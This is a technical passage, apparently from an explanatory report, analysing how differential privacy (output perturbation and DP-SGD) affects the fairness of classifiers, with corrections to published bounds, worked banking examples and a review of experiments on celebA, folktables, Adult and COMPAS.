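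The Gaussian mechanism then adds noise with standard deviation σ = 2Λ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(μnε) to each parameter, which typically moves the model by about σ√p. To limit the unlucky draws as well, the proof applies a Chernoff bound to the squared length of the noise. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

‖h_priv − h*‖ ≤ 2σ√(p · ln(2/ζ)) = Λ√(32 p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε),

where h* is the reference model and h_priv the private one.

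As an example that is not from the paper, suppose a bank fits a logistic regression with 20 parameters to data on 100,000 customers, with the same settings as in the earlier illustration of output perturbation (Λ = 1, μ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million). The noise added to each parameter again has a standard deviation of 0.021, so the typical distance is 0.095. For ζ = 1%, the lemma gives a limit of 0.44, so an applicant whose safe distance is above 0.44 will get the same decision from both models with at least 99% probability. With only 10,000 customers, the limit would be 4.4, which is too large to be of much use.

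The lemma's bound is conservative even here. The squared length of Gaussian noise follows a chi-squared distribution, whose exact 99th percentile gives a distance of 0.13. The exact percentile is the better choice for a bank that needs a number rather than a simple formula.

The rate cannot be improved in general. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds*, used a loss equal to half the squared distance between the parameters and a record, so the minimiser is the average record. They proved that for any private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset on which the output misses this average by at least order √p/(nε) (or by a constant, if that is smaller) with probability at least one third. A better algorithm might improve the constants, or have a smaller error on a favourable dataset.

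*On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection* (2022) illustrates the role of p. Each feature was split into several that add up to the original, which adds parameters but no information, and models were then trained with a logistic loss, with and without DP noise. With 10 inputs, the cosine distance between the private and non-private parameter vectors (which compares their directions but not their lengths) quickly fell towards zero during training, but it stayed larger with many inputs.

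### DP-SGD without clipping

The version of DP-SGD in Lemma 4.2 picks one record at random in each step and makes the update

h_next = Π(h − γ · (gradient of that record's loss at h + Gaussian noise)).

Here γ is the step size and Π moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set. The privacy argument combines three facts.

1. Replacing a record changes its gradient by at most 2Λ, so noise with standard deviation σ gives a single step some guarantee ε₀.
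2. A step uses any given record with probability only 1/n. This improves the guarantee to about 2ε₀/n, provided ε₀ is at most 1.
3. Over T steps, the privacy losses partly cancel, so the total grows with √T instead of T.

Together they give a noise variance σ² of order TΛ²/(n²ε²), ignoring logarithms.

The convergence proof bounds the squared distance to h*. Strong convexity ensures that each step multiplies this squared distance by about 1 − γμ, while the noise adds γ²pσ². The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so that a step of size 1/(2β) does not overshoot. The shrinkage and the noise eventually balance at a squared distance of order γpσ²/μ. (The proof in Appendix F omits the factor p, but the lemma includes it.) Since the starting distance shrinks geometrically, about (β/μ) · ln n steps are enough. Substituting this number of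 steps, T, into σ² cancels β and leaves a distance of order Λ√p/(μnε), the same as for output perturbation up to logarithmic factors.

### Checking the noise formula

Lemma 4.2 states the noise variance as

σ² = 64Λ²T² ln(3T/δ) ln(2/δ) / (n²ε²),

but the proof has T where the lemma has T². Earlier and later work supports the proof. Bassily and colleagues ran n² steps with a variance of 32Λ² ln(n/δ) ln(1/δ)/ε² per gradient. A formula proportional to T/n² gives a variance of this size when T = n², while one proportional to T²/n² would make it n² times larger. The variance also grows linearly with T in the more modern accounting of *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025).

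The extra factor of T hardly affects the rate in n because the lemma's training runs are short. It would multiply the distance by √T, or roughly √((β/μ) · ln n), which grows slowly with n but makes the bound worse when μ is small. In a run of n² steps, √T would equal n, and the bound would no longer shrink with more data.

The short runs create a more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss. When T = 1, the two formulas agree, and for the bank above they give σ = 0.002, while replacing a customer can change the gradient by up to 2. The single step uses that customer's record with probability 1/100,000, which is ten times the permitted δ, and the noise is then too small to hide it. Amplification by sampling fails here because it requires a single step to be reasonably private without it, a condition that Lemma 2.2 of Bassily and colleagues states as ε₀ ≤ 1. *Differentially Private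 Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) attaches a similar condition to the noise formula it takes from Abadi and colleagues. For single-record steps, that condition requires T to be at least of order εn², far more than ln n.

One way to keep the rate is to take n² steps with a step size that shrinks over time, as Bassily and colleagues do. They bound the excess loss, and under strong convexity a model with little excess loss must be close to the minimiser. The resulting distance is again of order Λ√p/(μnε) up to logarithms, and their proof does not need smoothness.

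The other repair is to use all n records in every step. The average gradient then has sensitivity 2Λ/n, so sampling is unnecessary, and the standard composition theorem gives the formula in Mangold and colleagues' proof, except with 2.5 instead of 3 inside the logarithm. This repair is not in their paper.

Full gradients also remove the need for Lemma 4.2's assumption that the average squared length of the individual gradients at h*, written σ*², is no larger than σ². These gradients average to zero, but they are not zero individually. In logistic regression with feature vectors of length 1, σ*² is roughly the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. For a bank, this error might be 0.15 regardless of the number of customers, while σ² falls as 1/n², so the assumption fails once the dataset is large enough. Mangold and colleagues say that variance reduction, a family of methods that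 make the sampled gradients vary less, can also remove the assumption.

Distances of "the same order up to logarithms" can also differ by a large factor. If the bank starts from zero parameters and takes 680 full-gradient steps, the formula with T gives a root-mean-square distance of at most 4.6, compared with 0.095 for output perturbation. Most of the difference comes from loose privacy accounting. T Gaussian releases give exactly the same privacy as one release with noise √T times smaller, and using this fact lowers the bound to 0.34.

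### Why the failure probability enters differently

The bound for output perturbation in Lemma 4.1 depends on the failure probability ζ through √ln(2/ζ), because the distribution of the distance is known and its tail falls off exponentially. The bound for DP-SGD in Lemma 4.2 depends on ζ through 1/√ζ, because the proof bounds only the mean of the squared distance and then applies Markov's inequality. The inequality implies that the squared distance exceeds its mean divided by ζ with probability at most ζ, and taking the square root gives 1/√ζ.

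The table shows how many times the root-mean-square distance (or the limit on it, for DP-SGD) each method allows.

| Failure probability ζ | Output perturbation | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6.3 | 100 |
| One in a million | 7.6 | 1,000 |

The weaker dependence comes from the proof and does not mean that DP-SGD produces models far from the non-private one more often. Bassily and colleagues give a general method for converting bounds on the mean into high-probability bounds with an extra logarithmic factor in 1/ζ. Vatan Khah and colleagues prove bounds with a logarithmic dependence for DP-SGD itself, but on the loss rather than the distance.

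### What fails without each assumption

**Strong convexity.** Suppose 50,001 customers have the value 1 and 50,000 have the value 0, and the bank minimises the average of |θ − value|. This loss is convex and Lipschitz but not strongly convex. Its minimiser is the median, which is 1, and changing one customer's value from 1 to 0 moves the median to 0. The sensitivity is 1 however large the dataset is.

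A regulariser restores strong convexity but also changes the reference model. The lemmas then apply to the distance between the private model and the minimiser of the regularised loss, which may be far from the model the bank would have trained without a regulariser. This distance also shrinks more slowly if the bank reduces μ as its data grow. With μ = 1/√n, it falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

**A Lipschitz loss.** With squared error, the minimiser is the mean, and one customer with a large enough value can move it arbitrarily far. Logistic regression avoids this only if the feature vectors have bounded length. A strongly convex loss cannot be Lipschitz over an unbounded parameter space, because its gradient keeps growing with distance. Both conditions can hold only on a set of diameter at most 2Λ/μ, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant and μ is the strong convexity constant. With a regularised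 loss, only the part that depends on the data has to be Lipschitz, because the regulariser's gradient is the same for every record and cancels in the sensitivity calculation.

**The parameter set must also be convex.** If the bank uses squared error on the customers above but allows only θ = 0 or θ = 1, changing one record again makes the best choice jump from 1 to 0, even though the loss is strongly convex. A convex set also guarantees that moving a noisy model back into it never takes the model further from h*.

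Only the DP-SGD lemma assumes that the loss is smooth. This excludes the hinge loss of support vector machines, whose gradient jumps at a kink. Near a kink, a fixed step size can keep overshooting, so the n²-step method reduces the step size as it runs.

Mangold and colleagues assume ε < 1 to get simple formulas, and say that this assumption can be relaxed. Their experiments go up to ε = 10, beyond the range that the standard proof of the Gaussian formula covers. The formula cannot hold for every ε, because the noise shrinks as 1/ε and eventually becomes too small to give the privacy guarantee. Extending the distance bound to very large ε therefore requires an exact calculation of the noise.

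### Clipping

Lemma 4.2 relies on the Lipschitz assumption instead of clipping, and clipping gradients to a norm C of Λ or more would have no effect. Neural networks have no usefully small bound on their gradients, so in practice DP-SGD clips them, which the lemma does not cover.

Clipping can move the point to which training converges. Suppose a quarter of the records have the value 10 and the rest have the value 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The minimiser is the mean, 2.5. With C = 1, each record at 10 pulls θ upward with a force of only 1, and each record at 0 pulls it downward with a force of θ. The forces balance at θ = 1/3. More data in the same proportions reduces the privacy noise but leaves the clipped solution 2.17 away from h*. (If the records at 10 all belong to one group, that group bears most of the error, a subject for a later section.)

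Raising C to 10 would remove the bias in this example but require ten times as much noise. For smooth convex losses and a fixed clipping norm, Vatan Khah and colleagues show that DP-SGD converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on both the clipping bias and the noise. Earlier high-probability analyses established convergence to the optimum itself by letting the clipping norm grow with the number of steps, but the noise needed for privacy then grows as well.

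### Neural networks

There is no general bound on the distance like those in Lemmas 4.1 and 4.2 when the loss is not convex. With such a bound, Theorem 3.2 would apply to neural networks. Mangold and colleagues left finding a tight one to future work, and research since then has bounded other quantities.

Output perturbation is difficult from the first step because the sensitivity is unknown. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) notes that one may then have to assume a pessimistic value.

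DP-SGD is difficult to analyze because small differences between models can grow during training. Under strong convexity, a gradient step brings two nearby models closer together. If the loss is only smooth, a step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + γβ. If γβ is 0.01, a difference introduced at the start could be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. Differences seldom grow this much in real training, but a proof that uses only smoothness has to allow for it.

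Parameter distance is also a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can move the parameters a long way without changing any predictions. Even a good bound on the distance might therefore be of little use for assessing fairness.

In *Inference and Interference*, Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify small images, switched between ordinary SGD and DP-SGD partway through, and measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of finished models. A hump in the loss means that the models lie in different basins, or in different parts of a basin that is not convex. After a short shared start, runs that finished with ordinary SGD reached the same basin floor. Runs that finished with DP-SGD usually ended in different basins, and those that reached the same one did not settle on its floor. Clipping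 appeared to matter more than noise. Ordinary SGD tolerated the amount of noise needed for ε = 1, but clipping at the corresponding level substantially reduced its accuracy. These experiments do not measure how the distance between private and non-private models depends on n, but they give little reason to expect a private network to end up close to its non-private counterpart.

Recent theory for non-convex losses does not bound the distance between the private and non-private models. Vatan Khah and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes small at some point during a DP-SGD run, up to a limit set by clipping and noise, but a non-convex loss can have small gradients at many points that are far apart. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) shows that, for smooth non-convex losses on a bounded parameter set, the privacy loss ε levels off as the number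 of steps grows, but this result does not describe where the model ends up. *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning for Multi-layer Neural Networks* (2023) compares private training with solutions close to the starting point of a very wide network, but it bounds the difference in loss rather than the distance between the models.

*Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) compares the curvature of the loss where training stops. With small step sizes and small ε, private training often stayed in flatter regions than non-private training given the same amount of computation. Earlier studies had found both flatter and sharper solutions. The paper suggests that privacy may only delay the move into sharper regions. If so, the distance between the private and non-private models would depend partly on when training stops.

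## The bound on the fairness gap and what it assumes

Theorem 4.4, the main result of Mangold and colleagues, multiplies the pointwise Lipschitz constant χ_k by the limit on the distance between the private model and its reference. For output perturbation, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

|F_k(h_priv) − F_k(h*)| ≤ χ_k(h_ref) · Λ√(32p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε).

The left side is the size of the change that privacy causes in the metric for group k. On the right, h_ref can be either of the two models. A second version of the bound covers DP-SGD without clipping. It depends on n, p, ε and μ in the same way up to logarithms, but has 1/√ζ where the formula above has √ln(2/ζ). It also relies on Lemma 4.2, whose noise formula needs the corrections described earlier.

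The published formula has an extra factor of L on the right-hand side, apparently left over from an earlier version of the paper. That version, *Fairness Certificates for Differentially Private Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022), defined χ_k as a weighted sum of means of 1/|score| and multiplied it by a single L for everyone. The published χ_k uses means of L/|ρ|, so it already contains L. Mangold and colleagues gave the formula without the extra factor in a talk in November 2023. The extra factor changes the bound whenever L is not 1. If every L were 0.1, the printed bound would be one tenth of what the proof supports.

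### What each factor does

| Factor | Effect of doubling it, with the others fixed |
|---|---|
| n, the number of records | halves the bound |
| ε, the privacy parameter | halves the bound |
| p, the number of parameters | raises the bound by 41% |
| μ, the strong convexity constant | halves the bound |
| Λ, the limit on a record's gradient | doubles the bound |
| χ_k, the fairness constant | doubles the bound |

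The factors in the bound usually change together. A bank with more records should also choose a smaller δ. If it sets δ = 1/n², going from 100,000 to a million customers shrinks the bound by a factor of 9.1, compared with 10 if δ stayed fixed. Adding features raises p, but good features can also lower χ_k by widening the margins.

A bank cannot improve its bound by changing the units of its features, even though Λ and χ_k both depend on the length of the feature vectors. If it multiplies every feature by 100, Λ and L both grow by a factor of 100. To keep the same scores, the parameters must shrink by the same factor, which requires a μ that is 10,000 times larger and cancels the growth in Λ and L.

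In the earlier example, the bank has 100,000 customers and its model has 20 parameters, with ε = 0.5. Lemma 4.1 limits the distance to 0.44 with 99% probability. If χ_k is 2, the theorem then limits the change in fairness to 0.87, or 87 percentage points, which is too loose to be reassuring. With 10 million customers and the same δ, the bound would be just under 1 percentage point.

The 99% probability is over the noise alone. If the noise vector is short enough, the inequality holds for every group and every metric at once, including groups chosen after seeing the model. Checking many of them therefore requires no correction for multiple comparisons.

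### What an auditor can conclude from the private model

The constant can be calculated from either model, which is useful to a bank that publishes h_priv and keeps h* secret. In their 2022 version, Mangold and colleagues describe an owner who needs a fairness audit but cannot share the model because of privacy concerns. The owner sends a differentially private copy to the auditing company, which inspects it and draws conclusions about the original.

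That version took χ_k from the secret model in the audit case, so the owner would have had to calculate the constant and hand it over. In the talk, Mangold and colleagues took it from the private model instead, so the auditor needs nothing further from the secret one. This is also safer, because a constant calculated from h* depends on the training data without added noise, and publishing it would leak information that the privacy guarantee does not cover. Publishing a constant calculated from h_priv on separate data does not weaken that guarantee.

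An auditor who wants the tightest answer can skip χ_k and count people, as follows.

1. Ask the bank for n, p, ε, δ, μ and Λ, and work out the distance R that the noise exceeds with only 1% probability.
2. Take a separate sample of people and find the share of each group whose safe distance under h_priv is at most R.
3. Measure the fairness gap of h_priv on the same sample, then add and subtract the two groups' shares.

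Suppose R is 0.13, the exact percentile for the bank above, and that 3% of group A and 5% of group B are within reach. If the private model approves group A 4 points more often than group B, the gap of the secret model lies between −4 and +12 points. The auditor cannot even tell which group it favours. With ten times as many training records, and shares that fall in proportion, the range would be 3.2 to 4.8 points. (These numbers are an added illustration.)

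Someone who has only the private model can also use this calculation to check how much less fair privacy could have made it. In the second case, the bank's unpublished model can be fairer than the private one by at most 0.8 points.

All of this assumes that the owner is honest. The auditor cannot check from h_priv alone that the bank drew the noise it described, or that h* is the model it uses for its own decisions. A bank could also draw the noise twenty times and send the draw with the smallest gap. That would lower the 99% and weaken the privacy guarantee, since the choice depends on twenty noisy copies of the secret model. Mangold and colleagues mention a cruder abuse, advertising such a certificate when the dataset is too small for the bound to be meaningful.

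### The experiments on celebA and folktables

The 2022 version did not test how tight the bound is. For the published paper, Mangold and colleagues trained logistic regression with an ℓ2 regulariser (a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector) on two datasets, CelebA and Folktables, and made it private by output perturbation. CelebA lists facial attributes for photographs of celebrities. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built Folktables from US Census surveys to replace an ageing benchmark, and introduced it in *Retiring Adult*. The number of Folktables records in the experiment matches their income task, which uses ten features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. On that task, always guessing the more common answer is correct for 63.1% of people, and plain logistic regression is correct for 77.1%.

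The privacy settings were ε = 1 and δ = 1/n². With 99% probability, the change in demographic parity is at most the value in the last row.

| | celebA | folktables |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 182,339 | 1,498,050 |
| Test records | 20,260 | 166,450 |
| Bound on the change in demographic parity | 0.0975 | 0.0026 |

On folktables, then, privacy can change the metric by about a quarter of a percentage point. The paper compares each group with the whole population, so the gap between two groups of equal size could change by twice as much, or about half a point. On celebA, the same calculation gives a possible change of 19.5 points, which could turn a mild disparity into a severe one.

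The bound for celebA is 37 times larger, partly because celebA has about an eighth of the records and roughly four times as many parameters (about 40 versus about 10). Those differences and the choice of δ account for a factor of about 15. The remaining factor of 2.5 must come from the margins, the feature vectors and the regularisation.

To see what the noise does, the experimenters trained 20 reference models on training sets ranging from 10 records to the full training set. For each one, they drew 100 private models and plotted the lowest and highest values of accuracy and of each fairness metric. They did the same for 20 values of ε between 0.001 and 10, using all the training records. The range of 100 draws is a rough guide to the tails, because even if a bound were exactly the 99th percentile, all 100 draws would stay within it 37% of the time.

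We can use the two values in the table to estimate how many records are needed before the bound starts to be informative, if we assume that the share of people within reach is proportional to the distance and that μ stays fixed. On folktables, the bound would fall below 10 points at around 40,000 records and below 1 point at around 400,000. On celebA, it only just falls below 10 points with the full training set, and would need about 1.8 million records to fall below 1 point. The bound depends as steeply on ε as on the number of records. At ε = 0.1, it would be close to 100 points on celebA and 2.6 on folktables.

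### Where the bound is loose

The plots include more than one version of the bound, which helps show where it is loose. One version uses the distance limit from Lemma 4.1. Another uses the measured distance between the private and non-private models instead. The talk adds a third, which uses the measured distance and also replaces each person's L with the refined version based on the projection of x onto the direction of the noise.

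We can use the calculations in the earlier sections to estimate how much each replacement should tighten the bound. At 99% confidence, Lemma 4.1 allows for a distance 4.6 times the typical one. For random noise, the refined L is smaller by a factor of about √p, which is about 6 on celebA and 3 on folktables. If the shares within reach fall in proportion, the celebA bound of 9.75 points would drop to about 2 points with the measured distance, and to about 0.3 points with the refined L as well. These are rough estimates, not results from the paper, but they suggest that most of the 9.75 points comes from the method of proof.

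An auditor can remove little of that slack. Both replacements require h* as well as h_priv, and anyone who has both models can measure their fairness directly. The auditor can still use the exact percentile of the noise, which cuts the distance by a factor of 3.6 for 40 parameters and 3 for 10.

Even the refined version still allows for every decision within reach flipping in the most damaging direction.

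### Why more regularisation does not remove the bound

For linear models, a bank cannot make the bound as small as it likes by regularising more strongly. Stronger regularisation increases μ, which is in the denominator, but it also pulls the parameters toward zero and shrinks the margins. The following argument, which is not in the paper, shows that the Markov form of the bound on accuracy has a floor that does not depend on μ.

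1. A linear model with all parameters equal to zero gives every label the same score, so everybody's margin is zero. Moving from there to h* changes a margin by at most L‖h*‖. Nobody's safe distance |ρ|/L can therefore exceed ‖h*‖.
2. At zero parameters, the gradient of the average loss has length at most Λ. By strong convexity its length is also at least μ‖h*‖, so ‖h*‖ ≤ Λ/μ.
3. Together these give L/|ρ| ≥ μ/Λ for every person, and the mean of L/|ρ| cannot be smaller than that either.

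Multiplying μ/Λ by the distance limit cancels both μ and Λ. The bound on the change in accuracy is therefore at least

√(32p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (nε).

For celebA, with p = 40, ε = 1, δ = 1/n² and ζ = 1%, the square root is about 407, and dividing it by 182,339 gives 0.0022. The Markov bound on accuracy therefore cannot be lower than about 0.2 percentage points for any μ. For folktables, the minimum is about 0.015 points. The minimums for the fairness metrics are twice as large because their constants in Corollary 3.3 each add two means.

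Real models stay well above the floor. A model could reach it only if every feature vector pointed along the parameter vector and the average gradient at zero had length Λ. In logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, Λ is 1 but the gradient at zero is never longer than ½, which by itself doubles the floor.

For example, suppose a bank fits a one-parameter logistic regression to data on 10,000 customers, with ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million. The single feature is either +1 or −1, and it matches the outcome (+1 for repayment) in 80% of cases. Every customer's safe distance is then the absolute value of the parameter, and the floor is 1.0 point.

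| μ | Parameter h* | Distance limit (99%) | Markov bound on the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 75 points |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 11 points |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.0098 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.00098 | 3.3 points |

The effect of noise on a linear classifier depends on the size of the noise relative to the length of h*, and regularisation can improve this ratio only up to a point. Raising μ from 0.01 to 1 lowers the bound a great deal, because at first the distance limit shrinks much faster than h* does. After that, the two shrink at almost the same rate, and the bound never falls below 3.25 points.

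The tightened versions of the bound can fall below the floor. In every row of the table, the distance limit is smaller than h*, so no customer is within the limit, and both the truncated bound and the Chernoff bound are exactly zero. With more features and a varied population, some people will usually be within the limit. Stronger regularisation then reduces the share of people counted only to the extent that it reduces the relative noise. It can also change who is near the boundary by changing the direction of h*.

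Because the reference model changes with μ, a bank that chooses μ = 10 to get a better bound learns nothing about how fair its model would have been at μ = 0.01.

### Training data, test data and the population

A bank that measures fairness on a sample and draws conclusions about the population has to add the sampling error mentioned earlier. Mangold and colleagues give its size in Lemma 3.4, which compares the fairness of one model in the population with the fairness of the other in a sample of n people and bounds the difference by

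χ̂_k · ‖h − h′‖ + a sampling error of order 1/√(n·q_k).

Here χ̂_k is the constant calculated on the sample and q_k is the group's share of the population. The full error is a weighted sum over all the cells of the population, and the smallest cells have the largest errors. For demographic parity, a small group's cells have almost full weight in that group's metric and almost none in a large group's metric, so the error mainly affects conclusions about the small group.

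Ten times as much data reduces the privacy term by a factor of about 10 but the sampling error by a factor of only 3.2. In a large dataset, a small group's sampling error can therefore be many times larger than the privacy term.

If a group made up 1% of the people in folktables and had margins like everyone else's, its privacy term would be close to the reported 0.26 points. The test set of 166,450 people would contain about 1,660 of its members. By Hoeffding's inequality, the approval rate measured on them would be within 4.0 points of the true rate with 99% probability. This sampling error is about 15 times the privacy term. To reduce it to 0.26 points, the bank would need about 390,000 members of the group, which would require a test set of 39 million people if it sampled at random. Loosening the privacy guarantee would therefore barely reduce the bank's uncertainty about how its model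 treats this group.

Using the training data in place of a test set gives a larger error, even though there are nine times as many records. The model has adapted to those records, so the lemma must allow for every model that training might have produced. It does so by adding the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is, which is about 10 for a linear classifier with 10 parameters and two labels. With the constants in the paper's proof, the 99% error is 69 points for a group with 14,980 training records, and would be 8 points even for a group that made up the whole dataset. The true errors of such a simple model are surely far smaller, but the lemma cannot establish that. A separate test set is the better choice for a bank that wants usable numbers.

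The same problem arises in fairness audits that don't involve privacy. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) treats a fairness gap as a random variable and cites earlier work in which ordinary sampling variation reversed conclusions about fairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as statistical evidence of a disadvantage. In very small groups, no result is extreme enough. For example, a model that refuses half of all applicants will refuse all four members of a group of four about 6% of the time by chance, so even four refusals are not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

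### An unfair reference model

The theorem compares two models and does not limit how unfair both of them are. The gap between groups can be large even when privacy barely changes it, as in results on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether a person in a 1994 US survey earned more than $50,000. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces these results from Pannekoek and Spigler, who used neural networks, which Theorem 4.4 does not cover. The difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions was 0.131 without privacy and 0.136 at ε = 0.1. This change of 0.005 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.015 in the non-private figure.

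The gap in the reference model depends on choices unrelated to noise, such as the income threshold. Ding and colleagues note that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 but the 89th percentile among women. Nearly all the women in Adult therefore fall below the threshold, and a standard logistic regression classifies 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 85% of people overall. When they moved the threshold, accuracy and the violations of demographic parity and equality of opportunity changed substantially. A bank that sets a different cut-off for a "good" customer could change its fairness gap by far more than the 0.26 points that privacy can contribute on folktables.

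A larger training set brings the private model closer to its reference, but Ding and colleagues found that it does not necessarily reduce the disparities between groups. If the reference model has a gap of 13 points, more data mainly makes it more certain that the private model has nearly the same gap. To get a smaller gap, the bank has to change the reference model, for instance by training it under a fairness constraint. The 2022 version of the theorem does not cover private training with such a constraint, which is left to future work.

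## How parameter noise moves demographic parity in a linear classifier

Mangold and colleagues bound how far privacy can move a fairness metric, but their bound does not give the direction. We can calculate the direction for a linear classifier with Gaussian output perturbation, because each person's chance of approval has a simple formula. Noise can open a gap between two groups that the reference model approves at equal rates, and adding still more noise closes the gap again. Noise can also narrow or reverse an existing gap.

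### Angular margins

Recall that output perturbation shifts a person's score θ·x by a normal random amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖. Dividing the score by ‖x‖ does not change its sign, so the private model approves x exactly when

m + σZ > 0, where m = θ·x / ‖x‖

and Z is a standard normal variable. This happens with probability Φ(m/σ), the formula of Kulynych and colleagues.

The person's angular margin m is ‖θ‖ times the cosine of the angle between θ and x, so it depends on the direction of the feature vector but not on its length. Its absolute value is the safe distance from the earlier section. Its sign gives the reference model's decision, whereas the sign of the confidence margin shows whether that decision is correct.

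The two applicants discussed earlier both scored 0.6, with feature vectors of length 2 and 6, so their angular margins are 0.3 and 0.1. At σ = 0.1, noise flips the first decision in about 0.14% of draws and the second in 16%. The more familiar geometric margin, |θ·x|/‖θ‖, is the distance from x to the decision boundary. It would not show this difference because it is the same for both applicants.

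*On the Impact of Output Perturbation on Fairness in Binary Linear Classification* (Emelianov and Perrot, 2024) proves that the distribution of angular margins determines how output perturbation affects group fairness. It also derives high-probability bounds on the fairness of the perturbed models relative to the original. The group calculations and examples below are not from the paper.

Demographic parity compares groups' acceptance rates. A group's expected acceptance rate is the average of Φ(m/σ) over its members, where m is a member's angular margin. Two groups with the same distribution of m therefore have the same expected rate at every noise level, even if one is much larger. For equality of opportunity, the average covers only the people who would repay.

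Noise pulls everyone's chance of approval toward one half but never past it. A majority vote over all possible draws would therefore reproduce the reference model's decisions. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) also notes this property for linear classifiers with Gaussian noise. The groups' expected approval rates can diverge because, as noise increases, some people's chances move toward one half much sooner than others'.

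### A gap that rises and then falls

Suppose 80% of group A have an angular margin of 0.5, 80% of group B have a margin of 0.1, and the other 20% of each group have a margin of −0.5. The reference model approves 80% of each group. The second column of the table shows roughly how many training records would produce each σ with the bank's earlier settings (Λ = 1, μ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶).

| σ | Training records | Expected rate, A | Expected rate, B | Expected gap |
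|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no privacy) | | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 21,000 | 80.0% | 67.3% | 13 points |
| 0.27 | 7,900 | 78.1% | 52.2% | 26 points |
| 0.5 | 4,200 | 70.5% | 49.5% | 21 points |
| 5 | 420 | 52.4% | 49.8% | 3 points |

At σ = 0.1, approved members of group A are five standard deviations above the boundary and almost never lose approval. Approved members of group B are only one standard deviation above it and lose approval in 16% of draws. Refused members of both groups are five standard deviations below the boundary, so they almost never gain approval and cannot offset group B's losses.

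The expected gap peaks near σ = 0.27. At that noise level, the members of group B who would be approved without noise have only a 64% chance of approval. That chance cannot fall much further, because noise alone never takes it below 50%. The corresponding members of group A still have a 97% chance, so more noise mainly lowers theirs, and the gap starts to close.

When σ is much larger than everyone's margin, Φ(m/σ) is close to ½ + 0.4 · m/σ, so the expected gap is about 0.4/σ times the difference between the groups' mean angular margins. With means of 0.30 and −0.02, the gap is about 2.6 points at σ = 5, in line with the table. This small gap should not reassure a bank, because the model is approving people almost at random.

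Less noise can therefore widen the gap. If θ stayed the same while the bank grew from 420 customers to 7,900, the expected gap would rise from 3 points to 26. With 100,000 customers, σ would be 0.021 and the gap would be practically zero.

The gap also rises and then falls when margins vary continuously within each group. Suppose the margins are normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in group A, and mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 in group B. The reference model approves 84% of each group. Adding σZ to a normal margin gives another normal variable, so a group with mean a and standard deviation τ has an expected approval rate of Φ(a/√(τ² + σ²)). The expected gap is 8 percentage points at σ = 0.1, 18 at σ = 0.5 and 3 at σ = 5.

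Kulynych and colleagues observed a similar levelling-out at high noise in real data, although they measured the instability of predictions instead of approval rates. They trained 5,000 private logistic regressions on a survey of Indonesian couples' contraceptive choices, adding the noise to the training objective. For each person, they estimated how often two models would disagree, on a scale where 1 means the predictions are as random as a coin flip. People aged 16 to 30 had less stable predictions than people between 30 and 40. As privacy became stronger, disagreement approached 1 in every age group, so the difference shrank. At ε = 0.5, the average disagreement was 0.90, and the models were not much better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

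### When noise narrows or reverses a gap

Now suppose the reference model approves only 60% of group A, so 60% have a margin of 0.5 and 40% have −0.5. Group B is as before, so without noise its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher than A's.

| σ | Expected rate, A | Expected rate, B | Expected gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 80.0% | −20 points |
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 67.3% | −7 points |
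| 0.15 | 60.0% | 59.8% | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 49.5% | +7 points |

Group B's lead in approval rate came from people whom the reference model only just approved, so moderate noise removes it. The reference model approved fewer people in group A, but by wider margins, so group A has the higher approval rate once σ exceeds 0.15.

These examples are relevant to a claim by Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Fairness of Differentially Private Margin Classifiers*, that a private classifier will be fair if its non-private version has a negligible gap. They trained private support vector machines and logistic regressions on three datasets and compared true positive rates, which equality of opportunity requires to be equal across groups. On COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended, the non-private linear support vector machine had a gap of 11.7 points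 between white and black defendants. On Adult, it had a gap of 7.2 points between men and women. Private training widened both gaps. On Default, a dataset about missed payments, the gap between men and women was 0.6 points, and private training barely changed it.

They argue that groups with similar true positive rates must have similar average losses, and therefore similar margins. The first example above is a counterexample. If everyone in it would repay, both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, yet noise can open a gap of 26 points. This is possible because the true positive rate measures how many people are on the right side of the boundary, not how far they are from it.

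The experiments fit the margin account well. On Default, Ruan and colleagues plotted the margins and found very similar distributions for men and women. On COMPAS, black defendants had smaller margins than white defendants among those the model correctly predicted would not reoffend. White defendants had smaller margins among those it wrongly predicted would reoffend. Noise was therefore more likely to change a correct prediction of not reoffending for black defendants, and more likely to correct a wrong prediction of reoffending for white defendants.

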